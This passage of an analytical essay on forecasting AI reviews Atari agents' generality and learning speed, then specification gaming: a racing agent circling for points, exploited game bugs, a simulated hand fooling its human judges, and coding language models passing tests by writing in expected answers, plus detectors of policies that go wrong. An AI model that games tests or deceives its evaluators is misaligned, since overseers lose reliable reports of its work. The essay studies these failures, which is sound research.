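These claims and doubts are mostly compatible because they concern different kinds of generality. An algorithm is general if it can learn many games, even if researchers train a new network for each one. A trained network is general if it can play many games itself, and a skill is general if it helps with a new game or still works after the original game changes. Bellemare and colleagues mainly hoped for a general algorithm, whereas Lake and Marcus doubted that the skills were general.

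### One algorithm, trained again for each game

Researchers got the general algorithm they had hoped for. DeepMind chose DQN's settings by trying a few on five games, then used the same settings on all 49. This could easily have failed. One of the 2012 learners, which tried to pick out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five games used for tuning, but Bellemare and colleagues report that its performance fell dramatically on the others. By 2020, one algorithm could beat the human tester on all 57 games, although by then researchers had been tuning their methods on those games for years.

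An algorithm might still do well by memorising a sequence of button presses. Machado and colleagues showed this with a program called the Brute, which ignores the screen and replays the highest-scoring sequence it has found. It could compete with learning agents as long as the game always ran the same way. As a remedy, they proposed sticky actions, where on each frame there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one. If a memorised sequence depends on 20 precisely timed changes of action, the chance that all 20 happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

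Random disturbances sharply lowered the scores of some agents that had learned more than a fixed sequence of actions. Salimans and Chen trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge for about 50 billion frames, and it averaged 10,000 points with random disturbances, compared with 74,500 without them. They add that people's scores also fall under such conditions, though apparently by less. The effect was small for the strongest agents, since MEME still beat the human tester on all 57 games when sticky actions were used. Memorisation therefore does not explain the agents' success on the suite as a whole, even if it inflated some individual scores.

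"Superhuman" also depends on which human. Agent57's average on Montezuma's Revenge was about twice the tester's score but less than 1% of the human record. In 2019 Marin Toromanoff and colleagues proposed SABER, a test that measures agents against world records and caps exceptionally high scores so that a few games can't dominate the average. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives figures for LBC, one of the highest-scoring agents:

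| | LBC | Human world records |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, with the professional tester at 100% | 11,236% | 123,000% |
| Capped mean, with the world record at 100% | 76.67% | 100% |

An agent can therefore average more than 100 times the tester's score and still score well below the best human players. This gap affects whether the agent should be called "superhuman", but it is weak evidence about how general its ability is, because record holders may have practised one game for years and hardly anyone could match the records in all 57 games.

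A better test of a general algorithm is to have it play through physical equipment. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, built a robot that moves a real joystick while a camera films the game on a small screen. The game still runs in an emulator, but it doesn't wait for the agent to decide, and the equipment takes about a sixth of a second to respond. With the same settings for all six games, a descendant of DQN improved at every game within five and a half hours, in each of at least four attempts. The experiment shows that this kind of learning works on a physical device, but it included no comparison with human scores.

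### One network for many games

Agent57 was really 57 agents, because DeepMind trained separate networks for each game. The network that played Pong knew nothing about Breakout.

In 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, describe images and stack blocks with a robot arm. It learned mainly by imitating recordings of specialised agents that had already learned each game. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports scores for JAT, a similar but more recent agent. JAT reaches 772% of the tester's level on Boxing and 270% on Assault, but only 25% on Breakout, 8% on Asterix and 1% on Asteroids. In 2015, DQN reached 1,327% on Breakout with a network trained only for that game.

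The same paper reports a test in which JAT adjusted its choices during play, using the rewards it got. This raised its score on Alien from 17% to 26% and on Chopper Command from 25% to 46%, but slightly lowered its scores on Asterix and Breakout.

One network can play many Atari games, but JAT's breadth made it much weaker at several of them. Playing many games also doesn't show that knowledge of one helps with another, because a large enough network could store a separate policy for each.

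### What happens when the game changes

In the 2017 paper *Schema Networks*, researchers at the AI company Vicarious tested a worry like Marcus's. They trained A3C on a version of Breakout and then changed the game slightly, for example by raising the paddle or adding an unbreakable wall. A3C then played much worse. Their own program, which learned rules about how objects affect one another, did far better on the changed games. However, it was given a list of objects and their positions, so it did not have to identify the objects from pixels.

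Blüml and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2025. They changed games by overwriting parts of the console's memory while the game ran, and chose changes that should make little difference to a person or make the game easier. For example, they stopped the cars in Freeway and removed the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo. They then tested trained agents on the changed games without further training.

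The cause of the failure is clearest in Pong, where the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. The height of that paddle is a good clue to the height of the ball, and agents learned to rely on it. In the changed version, the opponent stands still after hitting the ball. This makes the game no harder for a person, but the agents start to miss. Maps of which parts of the screen mattered to an agent had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

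Every type of agent got worse on average when the games were changed. IMPALA, a DeepMind agent from 2018, declined least among those that learn from pixels, but it lost more than half its score on 10 of 15 changed games. About 130 people recruited online played these games after 10 to 15 minutes of practice, and their scores rose on 13 of the 15.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them, and the people could keep learning during their 15 minutes on the changed game, while the agents' networks were frozen. The test also did not include Agent57 or MuZero. But all the agents also did worse on a wider set of about 30 changes, and the unfairness doesn't easily explain why an agent couldn't cross an empty road. A brittle agent can still play well, though, since IMPALA's average on the changed games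 stayed above human level.

Agents can fail even when their conditions change unintentionally. Javed and colleagues moved trained agents to a second robot built to the same design, and scores fell on all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. In two games, they let the agent continue learning on the new robot, and its play improved. This suggests that the learning algorithm can partly make up for the loss, but the skill the agent had already learned did not carry over intact.

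Lake and Marcus were right about the Atari agents in this sense of generality. A forecaster who assumed that an agent with superhuman scores at Breakout understood the game would have made bad predictions about what the agent could do next.

### From 39 days of play to two hours

Lake and his co-authors had also objected to how much play DQN needed, and progress on this problem was much faster. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) describes the usual test, Atari 100k. An agent gets 400,000 frames of each game, or an hour and 51 minutes of play, which is close to the two hours of practice that DeepMind gave its human tester. DQN had used 500 times as many frames.

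EfficientZero, a version of MuZero published in 2021, was the first agent to pass the tester's level on this test, with a median of 109% and a mean of 194%. Among other changes, it learned to predict an internal summary of the next screen, so it could learn something about how the game worked from each moment of play, even when it scored no points.

BBF reached a similar level in 2023 without looking ahead. It used a much larger network than DQN and made up to eight updates per step of play, compared with DQN's one update every four steps. So many updates on so little experience would normally lead a network to memorise it. BBF countered this partly by resetting some of the network's layers at intervals, and partly by training the network to predict its own future summaries of the screen.

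Progress since then has been less dramatic. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) compares several agents that learn a model of the game:

| Agent | Year | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 125% | 49% |
| STORM | 2023 | 127% | 58% |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | 146% | 37% |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 157% | 71% |

None of these matched EfficientZero's results from 2021. Its successor, EfficientZero V2, still held the record in mid-2025.

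In November 2026, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, combined five copies of BBF and averaged their estimates. If five estimates had independent errors of the same size, averaging would cut the typical error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Real copies make some of the same mistakes, so each copy had its own memory of past play to keep them as different as possible. The team measured the average of the middle half of the scores, which ignores the extremes:

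| Agent | Middle-half average | Computing, compared with BBF |
|---|---|---|
| BBF | 84% | 1 |
| BBF, one network about five times as large | 72% | 14 |
| Five copies of BBF | 96% | 8 |

The gain was modest and took a lot of computing, and the combined agent beat BBF on only 15 of the 26 games. All three agents made two updates per step instead of eight to save computing, so the method could do better than 96%.

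The two-hour results also cover fewer kinds of difficulty than the full suite, because the benchmark's 26 games exclude those that need advanced exploration or a long memory. Even so, four of the six learning agents that *DyMoDreamer* lists scored zero on Freeway, where random moves almost never earn a point.

The 2016 survey asked about agents beating novices at half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of play. By late 2021, EfficientZero could match a professional on about half of 26 selected games after two hours. That was six times as much play as the question allowed, and the set of games was easier, but the opponent was much stronger. The researchers' general expectation that agents would soon learn much faster therefore looks more accurate than the verdict "not achieved" suggests.

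### Betting on Montezuma's Revenge

Forecasters on Metaculus treated Montezuma's Revenge as a sign of general ability. In a well-known question on the site, an AI system counts as "weakly general" only if it can, among other things, explore all 24 rooms of the game's first level after less than 100 hours of play.

Anthony (2017) posted a simpler question on the site, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* When forecasting closed in August 2018, the estimate was June 2019. If beating the professional tester counts as competence, RND achieved it in October 2018, so the estimate was only eight months too late.

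In early 2021 they were wrong in the other direction. Two Metaculus questions, *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) and *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021), were about the best score by a program without built-in knowledge of the game.

| Date in question | Forecasters | Middle half of the forecast | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 42 | 46,770 to 379,500 | 80,950 | 43,800 |
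| February 2023 | 35 | 137,400 to over 1.5 million | 1.08 million | 43,791 |

The result was almost identical to Go-Explore's 2019 average of 43,763. Forecasters had given a score that low less than a one-in-four chance. They probably expected the recent pace to continue, since the best score had risen from near zero to over 40,000 in about three years, and Go-Explore had scored far higher with knowledge of the game. But by 2021 agents had beaten the tester on every game, so labs had little to gain from raising the score on one of them, and the trend could continue only if they kept trying.

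The third question, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), asked when an AI would learn the game in less than 30 minutes. The estimate has slipped from July 2025, with 58 forecasters, to February 2026, with 61, and then to April 2026, with 62.

Half an hour is about 27,000 decisions at DQN's rate. Random play earns one reward in about half a million steps, so an agent exploring at random would have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of finding the first key in that time. RND had trained on more than a year of play. The two-hour agents' results don't help here, because their 26 games do not include Montezuma's Revenge. To learn it in 30 minutes, an agent would almost certainly need to start with some information about what keys, ladders and skulls do.

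### Language models at the joystick

Large language models have that kind of knowledge because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing and, in many cases, pictures. At first it did not help them much. *Atari-GPT* (Waytowich, White and colleagues, August 2024) found that models which looked at the screen and chose each move were "not yet capable" of playing Atari.

A year later Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on seven hard-exploration games. They gave it four frames and the list of actions, but no training and no rules. The table compares some of GPT-4o's scores with Rainbow's at two stages of Rainbow's training.

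| Game | GPT-4o, untrained | Rainbow, 250,000 steps | Rainbow, 25 million steps | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 21 | 8 | 32 | 29.6 |
| Gravitar | 500 | 64 | 2,405 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 544 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | −1,000 | 503 | 1,573 | 69,571 |

On Freeway, GPT-4o immediately identified that the chicken should go up, which several agents trained on two hours of play never learned. On Montezuma's Revenge, it correctly identified the key as the goal but could not time its jumps. Sasso and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing. DQN had almost the opposite problem, with excellent timing but no concept of a key.

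The same weakness showed up in other games. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, May 2025) tested leading models on ten games from the 1990s, and the models struggled to get past the beginning of any of them. In real time, they were often so slow to answer that the game had already changed.

One solution is for the language model to write a program that plays the game, instead of choosing every move itself. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, write a short program for each of six Atari games. After each game, the model received a record of it and revised the program.

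Its first attempts at Pong moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The model then changed the target to

predicted height = current height + 5 × vertical speed

and made the paddle stop closer to the target. The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next game. The whole process took 25,312 steps of play. When the same model chose each move itself, it scored −17. PPO still did better on Pong, Breakout and Freeway after 20 million steps, but the written programs beat it on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby.

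These scores are the best single games from each run, so they overstate the method's typical performance. The programs also received a list of objects with their speeds instead of pixels, and the model's training data surely included text about Pong. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how fast the model learns from nothing, though people don't start from nothing either. Tenenbaum and Gershman, who co-wrote the 2016 critique, also worked on this paper. The method has much of what they had said DQN lacked, including objects and explicit rules that a programmer can read and change.

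Similar methods have made some progress on Montezuma's Revenge. *PoE-World* (2025) builds a simulator of the game out of many small programs and uses it to plan moves. Given a demonstration that never scored a point, it got the first key in both the original game and a rearranged version. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had one language model write a single simulator and another model use it to choose moves. The simulator predicted the player's exact position after 48.7% of the chosen moves, and the system completed five of eight subgoals. But the system was given the positions of the walls, among other help, and was returned to the last checkpoint whenever it died or got stuck, so it is still some way from learning the game in half an hour from the screen.

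Larger models did better on much longer games in 2026. In September, *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had finished NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt. The model wrote all the software it used to play and was allowed to consult the game's source code. In October, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reported that four copies of a Google model had defeated the game's final dragon in just over 27 hours, writing 2,783 programs and dying 605 times. They played on the Easy setting and controlled their characters through a programming library. Neither model was built for the game it played, although the training data for both probably included a great deal of text about those games.

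An unfamiliar game is a harder test of general ability. On the prediction market Manifold, traders in *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game* at one point gave a 39% chance that, before 2026, an AI trained on a range of games would reach human level at a new type of game within an hour. Results from 2025 suggest that no AI did so in time. But one may have reached that level soon afterward. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar puzzle games.

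### Did general systems grow out of Atari agents?

Some methods tested on games were later used to train language models. OpenAI introduced PPO in 2017, tested it on Atari games and other tasks, and later used it to train language models from people's ratings of their answers. OpenAI and DeepMind also tested learning from people's ratings on Atari games in a 2017 experiment. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

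Pre-training has a different history. A model gets most of its knowledge of the world at this stage, by learning to predict text and other data that people produced. Playing Pong or Breakout could not have supplied that knowledge. The researchers who saw Atari as a stepping stone were therefore partly right about the learning methods, but anyone who expected a general system to come from an agent that mastered one game after another was wrong, at least up to 2026. Gato was the closest attempt, and it needed examples from specialised agents to learn its games.

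## 2013 to 2026: strategies the designers did not expect

Nearly all the forecasts so far were about how well an agent would play or when it would win, and hardly any were about how it would play. The way agents play has repeatedly surprised their designers, who have seen both brilliant moves and behaviour they did not want.

Some of these surprises are good play that observers had not thought of. In others, the agent exploits a bug, which is behaviour in the game or simulator that its programmers never intended. In the rest, the software works correctly but the reward measures the wrong thing. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the phrase as behaviour that satisfies the literal terms of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their definition also covers many exploited bugs, but keeping these separate is useful because a designer has to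 look for bugs in the software, not in the reward.

| Case | Reward | What the designers expected | What the agent did | Kind of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 2015 | Points for bricks | High scores, but not by tunnelling | Sent the ball behind the wall | Good play |
| Go, 2016 | Winning | Strong moves, none in particular | Played a move experts would almost never choose | Good play |
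| CoastRunners, 2016 | Points for hitting targets | A fast finish | Circled, hitting the same three targets | Specification gaming |
| Q*bert, 2018 | Points | Progress through the levels | Made the game award nearly a million points | Exploited bug |
| Hide-and-seek, 2019 | Staying hidden, or finding the hiders | Nothing new once hiders locked the ramps away | Rode across the floor on boxes | Exploited physics |

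### The tunnel and move 37

DQN learned to tunnel through the wall in Breakout, a strategy DeepMind's researchers had not thought of, according to Jacobson (2015) in *Artificial intelligence program teaches itself to play Atari games*. Normally the ball removes one brick and comes back, so every brick brings another chance to miss. Behind the wall, the ball bounces between the bricks and the top of the screen and removes several before it returns. The strategy needed less foresight than Kumaran and Hassabis suggested when they called it "surprisingly far-sighted", because every brick DQN removed while digging also earned points.

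Someone who knew Breakout well could probably have predicted the tunnel. CinemaBlend's *Google's DeepMind Artificial Intelligence Taught Itself To Play Breakout* reports that the agent discovered it after 600 games and that people pick up the trick much sooner, though this is an entertainment site's remark rather than a measurement. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) provides better evidence, because it used a very different learning method that also found the tunnel, although the agent often lost quickly when the starting conditions changed. If two unrelated methods find the same trick, the game must reward it strongly.

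Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol was much harder to foresee. DeepMind had trained the program to win, and the move helped it do so. But a player quoted by Google Arts & Culture said the move "goes against all conventional teaching", and AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human choosing it at one in 10,000. AlphaGo's search normally spends little time on moves that experts would avoid, so this one must have scored well enough in the search to outweigh that low estimate.

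Brundage could not have predicted the move from his pre-match estimate of AlphaGo's rating, because anyone who could predict AlphaGo's best moves could play as well as AlphaGo. A forecaster could still have said that a program stronger than the best human players would sometimes choose moves those players would reject, since otherwise it could beat them only by making fewer mistakes.

### A boat that never finished the race

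In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, players score by hitting targets along the route and get no direct reward for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that researchers included the game in a set of racing tests because they assumed the score would reflect how well an agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

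Some invented figures show how circling can score more than racing. Suppose the boat passes 30 targets in a normal two-minute race, and hits three in a ten-second circle in the lagoon. In two minutes it can complete 12 circles and hit 36 targets, 20% more than it would pass in the race.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the target points as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps on the way to the real goal. Designers can give such rewards safely if they base them on a measure of progress, called a potential:

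shaping reward = γ × potential after the move − potential before it

If the potential is the distance covered along the course and there is no discounting (γ = 1), the boat gains points by going forwards and loses the same number by going back, so it earns zero for a full circle. Under CoastRunners' actual scoring, it earned the points for three targets on every circle.

Anyone could have found this strategy without training an agent, by checking whether the targets reappeared and comparing the points per minute. The researchers evidently did not check, even though OpenAI had already helped write a paper about such problems. They knew that agents tend to exploit rewards, but that was not enough to identify which of their games had an exploitable reward.

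OpenAI suggested that agents learn from human demonstrations or feedback instead of relying on the score, but agents can exploit feedback too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it into thinking it had succeeded.

### Bugs in Q*bert and hide-and-seek

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained Atari agents with an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s. Training started with one neural network of about 1.7 million weights. In each round, the program made 798 copies of the network, added different random noise to each copy's weights and played one game with each. It then averaged the weights of the 50 best copies, counting the better ones more, and started the next round from that average.

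In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, one of the resulting agents finished the first level and then began jumping about, apparently at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know, the game did not move on to the second level, and the platforms blinked while the score climbed to nearly a million points before time ran out.

The agent could not trigger the bug reliably. It scored low in 22 of 30 test games, although its network was the same in all of them. The best Q*bert run averaged 263,242 points, about what eight games near a million and 22 low ones would give. A forecaster who saw only that average could easily have mistaken it for steady, excellent play.

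Another Q*bert agent found a loop that did not rely on an obvious bug. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points for an extra life, and it repeated the trick. Whether this counts as gaming the score depends on the purpose of the experiment. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when researchers use Atari to test learning algorithms, finding a loophole that raises the score is a good sign. It becomes a problem when they want the agent to do the task the score was supposed to represent.

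Forecasters had a reason to expect something like the Q*bert bug. Mnih and colleagues noted in 2013 that HyperNEAT's evolved players had already exploited design flaws in several Atari games. Forecasters could sensibly have given a high probability to another evolved agent doing so, but they had no obvious way to tell in which game or how.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is unusual because the team reported what it had expected. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes games between one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with boxes, walls and two ramps. At each step, the hiders earned +1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody earned anything, which gave the hiders time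 to prepare. The reward did not depend on what anyone did with the boxes or ramps.

After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and after another 10 million the hiders learned to drag the ramps away and lock them in place. The team had thought this would be the last new strategy. But by 380 million games, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and moving it across the floor while standing on it. The hiders responded by locking every box they could before building a shelter.

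Agents could ride the boxes because OpenAI's software let them push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. Someone could in principle have worked out what that rule allowed, but OpenAI wrote that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies. The team did block a cruder trick, which it may have anticipated. Agents lost 10 points for going too far outside the play area, and without that penalty the hiders ran away.

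Watching the agents train would have given little warning. They took about 270 million games to go from locking the ramps to riding boxes, more than twice as many as they had needed to learn to lock the ramps. An observer who stopped at 300 million games could reasonably have concluded that learning was over. The hiders' average reward was a poor guide too, since it kept falling even after they learned to stop the box-riders, probably because small teams ran out of time to lock every box. A smaller experiment would have revealed even less, because when the team cut the data in each update to a quarter or an eighth of the usual amount, the agents never learned to lock the ramps away.

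### Early predictions of the general tendency

People had predicted this kind of behaviour long before any of these cases. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that learning machines may develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". His evidence also came from a game, a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

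The mathematician Norbert Wiener also described specification gaming quite precisely, 56 years before the boat in CoastRunners exhibited it. He imagined a machine that learned to fight wars by playing a war game. If the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win a "nominal victory on points" while sacrificing the nation's survival. In another of his examples, a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy.

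Wiener was right, but it was fairly safe to predict that some learning machine would eventually do something like this, and he gave no dates or probabilities to check. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues made the more testable claim that a very good algorithm might find an intricate way to exploit a slightly wrong reward, while a weaker one would miss it and stay closer to what the designer wanted. This implies that tests on weak agents can make a reward look safer than it is.

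There is also a mathematical reason to expect loopholes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) asks when a substitute reward is "unhackable", meaning that an agent can never increase it while reducing the true reward. Suppose an agent has three possible behaviours, with these invented rewards:

| Behaviour | True reward | Substitute reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 9 |
| C | 10 | 10 |

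Both rewards rank C above B and B above A, but an agent can still raise the substitute reward while lowering the true one. An agent that does A half the time and C half the time averages 5 on both. If it switches to B, the substitute reward rises to 9 and the true reward falls to 1. The paper proves that when an agent can mix behaviours freely, two rewards that really differ can be unhackable only if one of them is constant.

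The theorem shows that almost any imperfect reward can lead an agent astray, but not that it will in a given case. In the table, for example, an agent that finds C gets the best possible result on both rewards. A forecaster therefore also needs to know which behaviours the agent is likely to discover.

### How common is it?

These examples cannot show how often surprises happen, because they may be just the memorable ones. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 by 2020, but nobody knows how many experiments produced nothing odd. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers who evolve programs for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and published 32 in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* as a "greatest hits" collection.

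Stories about unexpected strategies can leave out how rarely they appeared, as the Q*bert study illustrates. Its main results cover eight games with three long training runs each, and only one of those 24 runs had an average score that suggests the agent found the million-point bug. Even that agent probably triggered it in only about a quarter of its test games. People who know the study only from video clips may well think agents usually found the bug.

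Lehman and colleagues describe a bias in the other direction as well. Researchers usually treat such behaviour as a nuisance, fix the bug and publish only the corrected experiment, so most cases are never listed. Lehman and colleagues also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. Once someone has explained that the targets in CoastRunners reappear, it is hard to imagine not checking whether they do.

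So the anecdotes are good evidence that many kinds of exploit are possible, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often agents find exploits. That would require experiments that also count failures and uneventful results.

### When more capable agents do worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran such an experiment on four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these tasks, trained agents on them and measured how well the agents did on what they had defined as the true reward. They also varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

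| Task | Flaw in the reward | Did the true reward fall in larger agents? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
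| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting, instead of points | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Larger agents did worse by the true reward in five of the nine cases. In four of those, the change was abrupt, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. At a certain size, the agent switches to a different strategy, and the reward it is trained on rises sharply while the true reward drops.

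The clearest example involves a motorway junction. The designers want short journeys but reward high average speed. Smaller agents let their car merge, which slows the other traffic a little. Larger agents stop the car on the slip road and never let it join. To illustrate with invented figures, if the car merges with 19 others, all 20 travel at 100 km/h. If it stays on the slip road, the other 19 travel at 110 km/h, and the average for all 20 rises to 104.5 km/h even though one car never finishes its journey.

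A plot of the smaller agents' true reward would have given no reason to expect the drop. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to make AI systems safe. But the designers could have found this exploit, like the one in CoastRunners, by doing arithmetic on the reward. Such an analysis provides evidence separate from the trend in results, and here it would have been more useful.

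The fact that the two rewards usually rose together was also a poor guide to whether agents would exploit the flaw. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the flawed and the true reward early in training and at the agent's best. It was strongly positive in most cases where the agents went on to exploit the flaw, and negative only for the junction with average speed. The correlation reflects only behaviour that agents have already shown, so it is weak evidence about behaviour they have not yet discovered.

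In Riverraid, the one Atari game in the study, the training reward and the true reward instead rose together as agents got larger. The player flies a plane up a river and normally earns points by shooting enemies. Pan and colleagues trained agents to stay alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Larger agents shot less, but they also flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, which let them survive without doing anything.

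Longer training can also make an agent more capable. In the Riverraid test with too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks caused no problem, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell. The count of five out of nine therefore does not include a case in which more training led to the same kind of failure.

Five may also be too high. Pan and colleagues wrote all nine rewards to be flawed, so their results cannot show how often ordinary designers get rewards wrong. Two of the failures also depend on a debatable choice of true goal. In the insulin task, larger agents reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and they count as worse only because the true reward was the cost of treatment. In the COVID task, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but they count as worse because restrictions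 without visible illness might be unpopular. Many people would prefer the larger agents in both cases.

Even with those two removed, three abrupt failures remain, all in traffic. They show that good behaviour in small agents does not guarantee good behaviour in larger ones, but not how often the change is abrupt in other tasks.

### Detecting the change

It might be possible to catch a sudden change before it does harm, even if the change is hard to forecast. Pan and colleagues tested this with 74 trained policies, 38 of which they had labelled problematic. They left out policies that were hard to classify, which makes the test easier than real monitoring would be.

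Each detector compares the suspect policy with a smaller policy that people have checked and trust. It runs the suspect policy and, at regular intervals, measures how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are in the same situation, using either Jensen–Shannon divergence or Hellinger distance. The detector's score is the average or the range of these distances over the run, and a higher score means the policy is more suspect.

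The table gives the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task and flaw | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Junction, speed measured in one area | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
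| Junction, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector did well on some tasks and was close to guessing on at least one. The detector that used the range of Hellinger distances was best for COVID and worst for the junction where only one area was measured. To choose the right detector, a designer would have to know roughly what kind of failure to expect, which was hard to foresee.

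The samples are also tiny. With seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, the first row is based on 21 comparisons, so 81.0% means 17 were right. Pan and colleagues also report an F-1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problems caught. The best F-1 score on that task was 0.824, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies.

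More fundamentally, these detectors measure how much a policy differs from the trusted one, not whether it is harmful. A policy that had found the equivalent of move 37 would also differ. Krakovna and colleagues say there is no objective way to separate welcome surprises from unwelcome ones, so a person still has to judge the policy's behavior.

### Reward hacking in language models

The same problem, usually called reward hacking, affects language models that learn to write code by reinforcement learning. If the reward depends on passing a set of tests, a model may be able to earn it by writing the expected answers into the program instead of solving the task.

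*Investigating reward hacking*, by EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, describes a collection of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, built to study how models learn to exploit their reward. The group wanted to find out whether researchers can reliably detect when this happens and whether they can prevent it.

The group found it harder than expected to get models to exploit their rewards through reinforcement learning. It suspects that the Qwen 3 models it trained tend not to carry the habit from one coding problem to another. When the group trained models directly on examples in separate experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models picked up a general habit of exploiting coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 did.

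Because the two families differ, a rate of reward hacking measured in one could be badly wrong for another on the same problems. The difference also complicates forecasts based on weaker models. If a weak Qwen model behaves well and a stronger GPT-OSS model does not, the cause could be the extra capability, the different family or both. A useful test would compare several sizes within one family, as Pan and colleagues did with their agents, and record a prediction for the largest model before anyone trained it.

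A list of 26 exploits also has the limitation that Q*bert illustrates. Researchers can count how often a model uses the listed exploits, but that count could stay low while the model uses one not on the list.

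## 2020 to 2026: jumps in the scores of language models

On the Atari suite, the best median score rose gradually for years at a time, while scores on individual games jumped or stayed near zero. Similarly, researchers have often forecast quite accurately how well a language model will predict text on average, but have had much less success forecasting when it will be able to do a particular task.

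### Scaling laws for loss

In pretraining, a language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how researchers score these predictions. Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to the correct next word, "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92, and at 50% the loss would be 0.69.

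In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found a simple relationship:

loss ∝ (computing used in training)^−0.05

Ten times as much computing therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.89, whatever the starting point. A model with a loss of 3 would reach 2.67 with ten times the computing and 2.38 with a hundred times.

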